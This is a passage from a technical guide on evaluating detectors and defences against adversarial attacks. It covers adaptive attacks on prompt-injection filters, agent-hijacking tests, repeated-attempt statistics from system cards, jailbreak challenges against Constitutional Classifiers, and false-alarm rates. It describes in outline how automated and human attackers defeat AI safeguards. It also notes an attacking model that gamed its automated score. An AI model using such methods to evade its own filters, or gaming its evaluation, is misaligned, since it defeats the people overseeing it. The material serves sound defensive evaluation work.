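In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules), adapting their attacks to each defence. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically tested on fixed collections of known attacks or with general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence.

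Nasr and colleagues attacked defences using gradients, reinforcement learning, an automated search led by a language model, and human testers. They chose the methods that seemed most likely to work against each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence was a model trained to resist prompt injection. A standard set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, while the automated search succeeded 96% of the time.

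Four of the defences are filters that screen text for prompt injection. The table shows attack success rates when each filter protected an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template from the AgentDojo benchmark. The automated search could make up to 800 attempts per task and received the filter's score and label after each one.

| Filter | Fixed attack | Automated search |
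|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the search still succeeded on 71% of tasks. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

An attack succeeds only if the text passes the filter and the agent then follows it. Some failures may therefore be due to the agent, so subtracting these success rates from 100% does not give the filters' detection rates. With GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a filter, and the search succeeded between 49% and 81% of the time against the four filters. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to do better against GPT-5 Mini but did not test this.

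The human testers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and at least one person succeeded in each. This comparison favours the human testers, because many people could try each combination while the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

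The researchers checked successful attacks by hand because automated scoring can be misleading. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to get high scores by exploiting a known quirk of language models, so the scores were not evidence about the defence. Evaluators therefore need to inspect successful attacks as well as failed ones.

The study left out one type of defence, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The attacks could not have succeeded against this defence in most of the chosen tasks, because the agent reads the text too late for it to change the plan. Such defences suit only some work, since many tasks require an agent to choose its next action based on what it has read.

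CoDeL, the 2026 defence trained against evolving attacks, held up better in its developers' adaptive tests.

### Checking that the attack is strong enough

To check whether a failed attack was strong enough, an evaluator can use the test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, mentioned earlier, which plants a weakness in a copy of the defence. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

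1. Take an ordinary image and create random versions of it, some with small changes and others with the largest change the threat model allows.
2. Keep most of the defence's neural network, but train a new final layer to give these two groups different labels.
3. Run the original attack on the modified network. Every version with the largest change is now a successful attack, so a competent attack should find one.
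4. Repeat this for many images and record how often the attack succeeds.

The evaluator also tries random changes, using about as many attempts as the attack. If random changes work nearly as well, the planted weakness is too easy to find and the evaluator learns little about the attack from the test.

The researchers applied this test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences and required a success rate of at least 95%. Eleven failed. In one, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The researchers found that the evaluation code let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted weakness every time, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

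A defence that includes a tampering detector needs two tests. One checks whether the attack can find planted samples that the detector passes, and the other uses planted samples that it flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one test by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both. The original attack on one such defence scored 26% and 63%. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy under attack from the reported 99% to below 12%.

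Two flawed evaluations passed this test, one because the planted weakness was too easy to find and the other because the evaluators had given a sound attack the wrong labels. The published version also assumes a particular kind of neural network. To test a malware generator, an evaluator could modify a copy of the detector to let through any file with a certain combination of permitted changes, then check whether the generator finds that combination.

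In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) propose six indicators of problems in gradient-based attacks themselves, with a remedy for each.

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software cannot calculate it | Replace the component responsible with a smooth approximation |
| Tiny random changes to the input make the objective vary widely | Average over many random changes |
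| The attack finds a successful sample but returns a later, unsuccessful one | Return the best sample found |
| The objective is still improving when the attack stops | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The sample gets past a stand-in model but not the full defence | Include the missing components in the attack |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Rewrite the objective |

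Some of these problems are easy to fix. The developers of one defence had used only 10 attack steps and measured 48% accuracy under attack. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0%. Pintor and colleagues also found that the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks could discard a successful sample and return a later one that failed.

The same error affected a test of the malware detector MalConv. MalConv still detected 26% of 100 malicious files after the attack, but for 12% of the files, the attack had found a version that evaded detection and then discarded it. Keeping those versions would lower the detection rate to about 14%.

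These indicators reveal only known problems and apply only to attacks that use gradients. An attack that triggers none of them may still be too weak, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. The planted-weakness test complements the indicators because it works with any kind of attack.

### Objections to adaptive testing

Adaptive testing takes much more work than running a detector on stored files. An evaluator has to understand the defence, write new code and often run thousands of optimisation steps per sample. However, many defences fail before the most demanding stages. Carlini and Wagner first run a strong attack that ignores the detector, and if that succeeds there is little need for a more elaborate one. In the language-model study, the automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts, out of a maximum of 800.

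The result also depends on the tester's skill. A failed attack by a beginner is weak evidence of robustness, and developers testing their own work may have little incentive to succeed. Anyone can check a working attack, though, regardless of who found it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try to break their own defences by hand, since they know them best, and make it easy for others to try. Releasing the source code makes outside testing easier. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten methods they tested, even after asking the developers, and had to rebuild them.

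A third concern is that adaptive tests often give attackers unrealistic access. A criminal may not know a detector's weights or even that the detector exists. PAD-SMA caught nearly all the samples built without accounting for its added model, which is useful protection if attackers are unaware of that model. The usual reply is that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, a principle that goes back to nineteenth-century cryptography.

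Attackers may also need less access than defenders hope. Carlini and Wagner did not use the trained weights when they attacked the method that puts altered images in a separate class. They trained their own copy on different data, and 98% of the samples that worked on the copy also worked on the defended classifier. Nasr and colleagues' automated search defeated MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full information. Evaluators can show how much a defence depends on secrecy by testing it at several levels of access and reporting each result.

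Results from adaptive attacks are hard to compare across defences. If one defence faces an expert for a month and another a beginner for a day, the difference in their scores may reflect the testers more than the defences. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed between defences.

### Standard attack suites

A standard attack suite applies the same methods to every defence, which makes results easier to compare. AutoAttack, a widely used suite for image classifiers, combines several attacks, adjusts their settings automatically and generates new samples for each defence. The public benchmark RobustBench uses it to test submitted models.

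Pintor and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks on defences with flawed original evaluations. The attacks use the same search method but different objectives. The table shows accuracy under attack on 100 images per defence, counting rejected attacks as correct. The last column gives the result after they corrected the original attack using their indicators.

| Defence | Original attack | AutoAttack, objective 1 | AutoAttack, objective 2 | Corrected attack |
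|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (training that flattens gradients) | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Ensemble of varied networks | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Detector that adds a rejection class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Network that keeps only the largest values | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |

The results support running a suite of attacks instead of just one. Either objective alone would have made at least one weak defence look strong, but for the first four defences the better of the two came within two percentage points of the corrected attack. Both did much worse on the last defence, because neither averages out its unpredictable jumps. The full suite might have done better, since it also includes attacks that Pintor and colleagues did not run.

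A later system called Adaptive AutoAttack automatically tries different attacks, settings and objectives. Pintor and colleagues report that it outperforms AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that automation can replace a human analyst, because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences they studied.

AutoAttack also relies on changing pixel values freely, so evaluators cannot apply it directly to program files, network traffic or text. A comparable suite for malware would need to make only changes that keep the program working, and to handle features that are either present or absent. In the PAD-SMA tests, the choice of rounding method alone made a large difference.

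## How much effort evasion takes

An adaptive attack defeats most detectors if it has enough freedom and time. Suppose attackers can evade one detector by changing a single word, and another only after weeks of work. A test that records only success or failure gives both detectors the same result, although many attackers would give up on the harder one. Evaluators can capture the difference by measuring detection at several attack strengths, or by measuring the changes, attempts or time a successful attack needs.

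### Security evaluation curves

A security evaluation curve plots a detector's performance against increasing attack strength. Strength is often the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to a seed. A budget of zero gives the result of an ordinary test. Biggio and Roli illustrate such curves with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate without an attack, but its accuracy falls faster as the attack gets stronger, so a designer who looked only at the ordinary test would pick the less robust classifier.

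Biggio and colleagues measured real curves for spam filters. They took 20,000 emails in chronological order from a public collection, trained eight filters on the first half and tested them on the second. All eight add up word weights. The researchers used two learning algorithms, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words.

Each filter's score was the area under its curve of detection rate against false positive rate, counting only false positive rates up to 10%. This avoided choosing a single threshold. The largest possible score was 0.1, and a filter that caught 90% of spam at every false positive rate up to 10% would score 0.09. Dividing the score by 0.1 gives the average detection rate over that range. Higher false positive rates didn't count because losing legitimate mail harms users much more than receiving some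 spam.

The simulated spammer knows every weight in the filter and can add or disguise any word, up to a maximum number of words per email. The attack has three steps:

1. Rank all the words in the vocabulary by the size of their weight, ignoring the sign.
2. Go down the list, adding each missing word that has a negative weight and disguising each word in the email that has a positive weight.
3. Stop after the maximum number of changes.

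Because the score is a sum of weights, no other set of changes of the same size lowers it further. Each point on the curve is therefore the worst case for that filter and budget, whereas most generators give only an upper bound. The result applies to feature space, since the researchers changed the lists of words without writing the altered emails.

Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well, so a designer could have chosen any of them. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best however many words the attacker could change, and a designer who saw the curves would choose it, since it was no less accurate on unaltered mail. But every filter's score reached zero after between 30 and 50 changed words, which means it caught no spam even with a threshold that blocked 10% of legitimate mail.

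The curves of two detectors can also cross, which makes it harder to choose between them. In another experiment, Biggio and colleagues tested two settings of a network intrusion detector that learns what normal traffic looks like. They measured attack strength as the share of the training data that came from the attacker. The first setting was slightly better without an attack but fell behind once that share reached about 1%. The second hardly changed until the share passed 30%. The second setting is the better choice if an attacker could plausibly supply 1% or more of the training data.

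A correct curve of detection rate against attack budget never rises, because an attacker who may change ten words can also choose to change only five. If the measured rate rises with the budget, the search has missed attacks that it found at a smaller budget. The evaluator can correct the curve by counting every seed that evaded detection at one budget as evading it at all larger budgets.

### The smallest change that evades detection

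For each seed *s*, let *d*(*s*) be the size of the smallest permitted change that gets it past the detector. The spam message in the first section scored 2.7 against a threshold of 0. Disguising "pills" lowers the score by 2.1, and adding "meeting" lowers it by another 1.6, to −1.0. No single change is enough, so *d*(*s*) is 2. If the spammer can only add words, *d*(*s*) is 3 ("meeting", "attached" and "Thursday").

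These values determine the whole security evaluation curve:

worst-case detection rate at budget *b* = share of seeds with *d*(*s*) greater than *b*

The median of *d*(*s*) is the budget at which half of the seeds evade detection. Suppose two detectors face the same ten seeds. For detector A, three seeds need one change each and seven need 40. For detector B, three seeds need five changes each and seven need six.

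| Changes allowed | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 6 | 70% | 0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% |

The detectors would score the same on a test that allowed five changes. A has the higher median *d*(*s*), 40 compared with 6, but it is also the only one that fails after a single change. An evaluator therefore needs the distribution of *d*(*s*) as well as its median, especially if one missed attack could do serious damage.

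Lowd and Meek reported medians of this kind when they counted how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through. The strongest attack on PAD-SMA, the Android defence described earlier, succeeded on 36% of samples with ten changes, so the median number of changes needed was above ten.

A search can find a change that works but can rarely prove that no smaller one exists. The measured sizes are therefore upper bounds on *d*(*s*), and a median calculated from them may overstate the attacker's effort. Averaging only over the successful attacks leaves out the most resistant seeds, those that never evaded detection, and can make a strong detector look weak. The evaluator can include those seeds by recording their values as "more than the largest budget tested". The median can still be calculated if more than half of the seeds evaded detection.

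### Why the number of changes is a poor measure of cost

Counting changes gives them all equal weight. A spammer can add a word like "meeting" without any drawback, perhaps where the reader won't notice it, but disguising "pills" may confuse the customers the message is meant to reach. If adding a word has a weight of 1 and disguising one has a weight of 5, the two-change attack above totals 6, while adding three words totals only 3 despite making more changes.

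An attacker can also make many changes at once, as Pierazzi and colleagues did when they evaded Sec-SVM by copying working code. Once someone has written a tool that makes 200 changes automatically, the 200th takes no more effort than the first.

An evaluator can score each kind of change by the effort it takes and look for the evasion with the lowest total score. The scores require judgement and differ between attackers. Removing a suspicious function might be impossible for a criminal who bought a finished program but easy for its author.

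The number of checks an attacker has to pass can be a misleading measure of effort in the same way. Biggio and colleagues found in a simulation that an impostor who faked only one trait could sometimes fool a system that checks both fingerprint and face. Many people had assumed the impostor would have to fake both. With the threshold set to accept 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors, the system accepted 10% of impostors with a perfect copy of the user's face and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Real copies are rarely perfect, so these figures may be too pessimistic, but they show that a second check does not necessarily double the attacker's work.

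### Repeated attempts

Many attackers can try more than once. If a detector catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of 100 gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If each attempt independently has a 99% chance of being detected, the attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts. But the detection rate would also be 99% if 1% of the attacker's goals always succeeded and the rest never did. In that case, making 100 attempts at a goal would be no more likely to succeed than making one. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which a tenth of the goals succeed on 10% of attempts and the others never succeed.

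| How successes are spread | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds on 1% of attempts | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| A tenth of goals succeed on 10% of attempts | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 1% of goals always succeed | 1% | 1% | 1% |

More generally, let *p* be the average success rate of a single attempt. If attempts at the same goal are independent, then

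*p* ≤ share of goals achieved within *k* attempts ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The upper limit applies when every goal is equally hard, and the lower limit applies when attempts at any given goal either always succeed or always fail. The success rate on single attempts cannot show where a system falls between these limits. Evaluators should therefore make several attempts at each goal, report success by number of attempts, and keep the results for each goal.

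Whether repeating an attack counts as a new attempt depends on the system. A malware detector with no randomness gives the same file the same label every time, so an attacker has to change the file to get a different result. An AI agent may respond differently to the same text, so an exact repeat can succeed.

### Tests of agent hijacking

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute at NIST, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the effects of new attacks and repeated attempts. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes its tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo benchmark. The attacks were prompt injections hidden in material that the agent read during a legitimate task.

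The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using randomly selected tasks in a simulated workplace. On other tasks from the same workplace, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker might not need to know exactly what the agent is doing.

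CAISI tested the effect of repeated attempts on five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough. The 80% rate means that some attacks failed nearly every time, while others needed only a few tries.

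CAISI also recommends reporting each goal separately because the consequences differ. Data theft had a low success rate but would do far more damage than an unwanted email. The 57% average does not show that running a malicious program was both dangerous and often successful.

### Prompt-injection results in system cards

Some AI developers now publish such figures in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan recorded attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent and all goals equally hard, the 4.7% rate would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rate is close to this after ten attempts but well below it after 100, as would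 happen if attackers achieved the easier goals early and only the harder ones remained.

The setting makes a large difference too. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that, without extra safeguards, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in one coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

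In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives results from a newer version of Gray Swan's benchmark.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The strongest competing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The Fable 5.1 figures come from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. All the attacks came from a stored set of 1,804 that people had devised against other models in public competitions. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models, but none was adapted to Fable 5.1. The table therefore measures how much an attacker gains by repeating known attacks.

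Another test in the same card covers agents that use a web browser, with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 2.64%. All 29 came from ten scenarios, which gives developers a short list of weaknesses to investigate. If the successes had been spread randomly across the scenarios, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one. With the product's strongest safeguards, no attack succeeded.

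A safeguard can make each attempt much less likely to succeed yet offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The latest version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1. A filter that looks for injected instructions cut this to 12.80%, which raised the average number of attempts per success from about 1.8 to about 7.8. But the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36.

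Anthropic describes this test as deliberately permissive. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios, whereas real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking and risk discovery with each attempt. The scenario count is therefore best read as the result of a stress test against a determined attacker, and the rate per attempt as a guide to how quickly that attacker would succeed.

Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test reported. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts, while OpenAI's gave a single score.

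### Queries and the cost of getting caught

An attacker may send inputs, or queries, to a detector and learn from the responses. Evaluators can report the median number of queries before the first success, again counting seeds that never evaded detection as above the limit. The query count includes work that the number of changes leaves out, such as the test messages that a spammer in Lowd and Meek's experiments had to send to find the most effective words.

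The cost of a query depends on who controls the detector. Anyone who has a copy of an antivirus product can test files on it in private, as often as they like. An online service can watch for repeated failures and shut the attacker out. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt leads to exclusion with probability *q*. Then

probability of success before exclusion = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

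If a detector catches 99% of attacks and the service never excludes attackers, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If one failed attempt in 20 leads to exclusion, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being excluded drops to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 17%. An attacker who can open new accounts will then need about six per success. The detection rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluation of a whole service should include what happens after an alarm.

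Attackers are also limited by time and computing power, and evaluators can measure the use of both directly. These limits can matter more to an evaluator than to an attacker. For example, AIMED's search for working malware is slow, which is a burden for an evaluator who needs thousands of samples but would hardly be noticed by a criminal who needs one file.

### Human hours and Constitutional Classifiers

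For attacks that depend on human ingenuity, evaluators can measure effort in hours of skilled work. Anthropic did this for Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs for harmful content, such as instructions for chemical weapons. Another model generates the filters' training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

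Anthropic first invited people to attack a prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Rewards went up to $15,000, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, but none succeeded. However, the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The developers then built a less restrictive version and tested it on 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time with the filters. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

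In February 2025, Anthropic opened this version to a public challenge with eight levels. Over about a week, 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one.

The 95.6% block rate could not be used to predict how long this would take, but the earlier human test gave a rough guide. By the rule of three, no successes in 3,000 hours are compatible with a true rate of up to one per 1,000 hours, so one or two successes in the next 3,700 hours should not have been a surprise. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different versions of the filters and an expert's tenth hour is more likely to produce a success than a beginner's first. The totals also combine the work of many people. The average participant spent about 16 hours on the prototype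 and 11 on the public version, so neither test shows what one skilled person could do in a year.

A successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses less computing power and refuses fewer harmless requests. Testers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Since 1,700 hours is less than either earlier total, this result alone does not prove that the new system is harder to defeat.

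Larger competitions make a yes-or-no result even less useful. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so at least one success is weak evidence of how robust any one model is, but the number of successes differed sharply between models.

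The competition also showed that attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. The hours needed to attack a weak model from scratch may therefore overstate its protection, because an attacker can reuse a method developed for a more robust one.

### Why effort measures go out of date

Every measure of effort depends on the tools and skills available at the time. Biggio and Roli noted in 2017 that criminals with little skill could already use phishing kits, which automatically break into vulnerable websites and hide fake pages there. The effort needed to build such a kit doesn't indicate how much effort it takes to use one.

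AI agents can reduce the effort further by searching for attacks themselves. Shade made 8,000 attempts on each model in the coding test. Gray Swan trained the latest version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks than the previous one. The table compares the two versions on the same 40 scenarios, without the filter for injected instructions and with models that reason before they answer.

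| Model | Earlier Shade, successful attempts | Earlier Shade, scenarios | Latest Shade, successful attempts | Latest Shade, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The average attack on Opus 5 succeeded once in 37 attempts with the earlier attacker and nine times in ten with the latest one, although the models had not changed. Opus 5 resisted the earlier attacker better than Fable 5.1 did, but did worse against the latest one. Measuring effort relative to another model would not have avoided the problem, because that works only if better tools affect both models equally.

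These results also depend on the whole system under test. A safety classifier sent about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and all of the latest attacker's successes came from that model's responses. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 itself answered led to a successful attack.

An effort measurement should carry a date and describe the attacker's tools, access and limits. Developers who adopt a stronger attacker also need to run it on their older systems, as Anthropic did when it made the latest version of Shade its main coding test. That attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 86.87% against Fable 5. Without the second figure, readers could have compared 56.87% with Fable 5's old rate of 9.70% and concluded that robustness had fallen steeply.

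## False alarms and the choice of threshold

A detector that flags every input catches 100% of any set of generated attacks, but it is useless because it also blocks every legitimate file and message. Developers can move any detector towards this extreme by lowering the threshold or training it to flag more inputs. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

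### The curve of detection rate against false positive rate

An evaluator can lower the threshold step by step and plot the detection rate against the false positive rate at each step, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from 0% on both axes, where the detector flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. Flagging inputs at random gives a point on the straight line between these ends. For example, flagging by coin toss catches half of the attacks and stops half of the legitimate inputs. A useful detector's curve has to lie above that line.

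Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the probability that a random malicious input scores higher than a random benign one. The area gives equal weight to all false positive rates, including those that no operator would accept. Suppose detector A catches no attacks at false positive rates below 1% and all attacks at higher rates. Detector B catches 90% of attacks with no false alarms, and its curve then rises in a straight line to 100%. A has the larger area, 0.99 compared with 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it catches nothing, while B catches 90%.

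In the 2026 test of prompt-injection detectors, Liu found that giving the detector Sheltron the user's request as well as the text to be screened raised its area under the ROC curve from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation does not describe this use, so the model may not have been trained for it.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends drawing the curve only up to a tolerable false positive rate and computing the area under that part, as the spam experiment in the previous section did. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a detector ranks prompts from how well it decides which to block under a limit on false alarms.

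The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on the use, but it is usually low. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a widely used prompt-injection detector, caught 22.8% of attacks at a setting that wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless inputs. The researchers doubted that any model provider would accept so many false alarms.

### Rare attacks and the base rate

Small false positive rates matter because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a detector scans a million files, of which 100 are malicious, and catches 95% of the malicious ones.

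| False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of flagged files that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 48.7% |

The last column is the detector's precision. If *π* is the share of inputs that are malicious (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

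Raising the first-row detector's detection rate to 100% would catch five more malicious files and increase precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting its false positive rate to a hundredth of the current value would raise precision to nearly 50%.

The problem is easy to miss in a laboratory test. At a false positive rate of 1%, the same detector would catch 950 of 1,000 malicious files and raise 10 false alarms on 1,000 benign ones, for a precision of 99%. Judging a detector by its detection rate and false positive rate while ignoring how rare attacks are is the base-rate fallacy.

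Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's usefulness more than the ability to recognise intrusions does.

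The argument also depends on how people respond to alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but studies of power stations, ships and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Burglars, for example, have long had reason to trigger an alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false ones.

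### What has been answered since

Axelsson compared the required rate with published results and found that several detectors produced between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms. A few came close to the required rate, mostly ones that looked for known attack patterns. Two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that typical false alarm rates had improved by a factor of ten at best, while the volume of data had grown by a larger factor.

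Erbacher calculated how much work false alarms would create for analysts. An organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes a day handles about 120 million network packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, it produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst can examine 12 alerts an hour, the organisation would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation assumes that someone examines every flagged packet separately, which no organisation would attempt, and Erbacher acknowledges that false alarms are less of a problem for detectors that examine whole connections.

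*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the same difficulty with a detector for commands that misuse legitimate tools already installed on a computer. When the researchers ran it on live commands from many clients, it produced far more false alarms than they had expected, and they traced this to the base rate.

Operators can reduce false alarms by combining evidence before acting. In the example of a million files, suppose an operator acts only when two detectors both flag a file, and each has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the pair catches about 90 of the 100 malicious files and raises about 100 false alarms, compared with about 10,000 for one detector. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the benefit is usually smaller. *Intrusion-Detection Policies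 for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

Erbacher suggests removing known legitimate traffic before detection and merging repeated alerts afterwards. Some researchers argue that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but Erbacher points out that nobody had tested this claim. Filtering and merging can make a detector with many false alarms usable, but its precision still depends on the base rate.

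The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per tool output or per task. An AI agent may read many tool outputs, such as emails and database records, during one task. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each output, it will interrupt 18% of harmless tasks that involve 20 outputs (1 − 0.99²⁰). Liu tested detectors on harmless outputs from the AgentDojo benchmark. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

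### Setting the threshold

Evaluators usually control false alarms by choosing a false positive rate, finding the threshold that gives that rate on benign inputs, and reporting the detection rate at that threshold. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) found that earlier malware studies had often chosen the threshold on the test set itself. A threshold chosen this way meets the target rate on the test set by construction, so the result does not show whether the detector would meet the target on new files. The paper recommends setting the threshold on separate data and checking the false positive rate on the test set.

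The number of benign inputs limits how precisely an evaluator can set a threshold for a target false positive rate. *PVDetector* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detection, set thresholds for a false positive rate of at most 1% using 100 benign queries. A threshold at the second-highest of 100 benign scores flags one of the 100 queries. But on new queries of the same kind, it would flag about 2% on average, and there is a 5% chance that its true false positive rate is above 4.7%. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 30,000 benign inputs without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.01%.

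The benign inputs also have to resemble those the detector will receive in use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors that read a language model's internal activity, compares thresholds set on 200 prompts from a curated collection with thresholds set on prompts from real users. For each threshold, it measures the false positive rate again on prompts that were not used to set it. This can reveal a threshold that works only on curated data.

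### How hardening can increase suspicion

Hardening a detector by training it on generated attacks can raise its scores for benign inputs as well as malicious ones, because many attacks add features typical of benign inputs. In the spam filter from the first section, "meeting" has a weight of −1.6, so spammers add it to their messages. Retraining on those messages might change the weight to −0.4.

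Retraining also affects legitimate email. With the constant of −1.0, the score of a legitimate email that contains "cheap" (1.2), "order" (0.4) and "meeting" rises from −1.0 to 0.2, so the filter now blocks it. The retrained filter will catch more of the altered spam partly because it gives a higher score to any email that contains "meeting".

The invented figures below show how this can pass for robustness.

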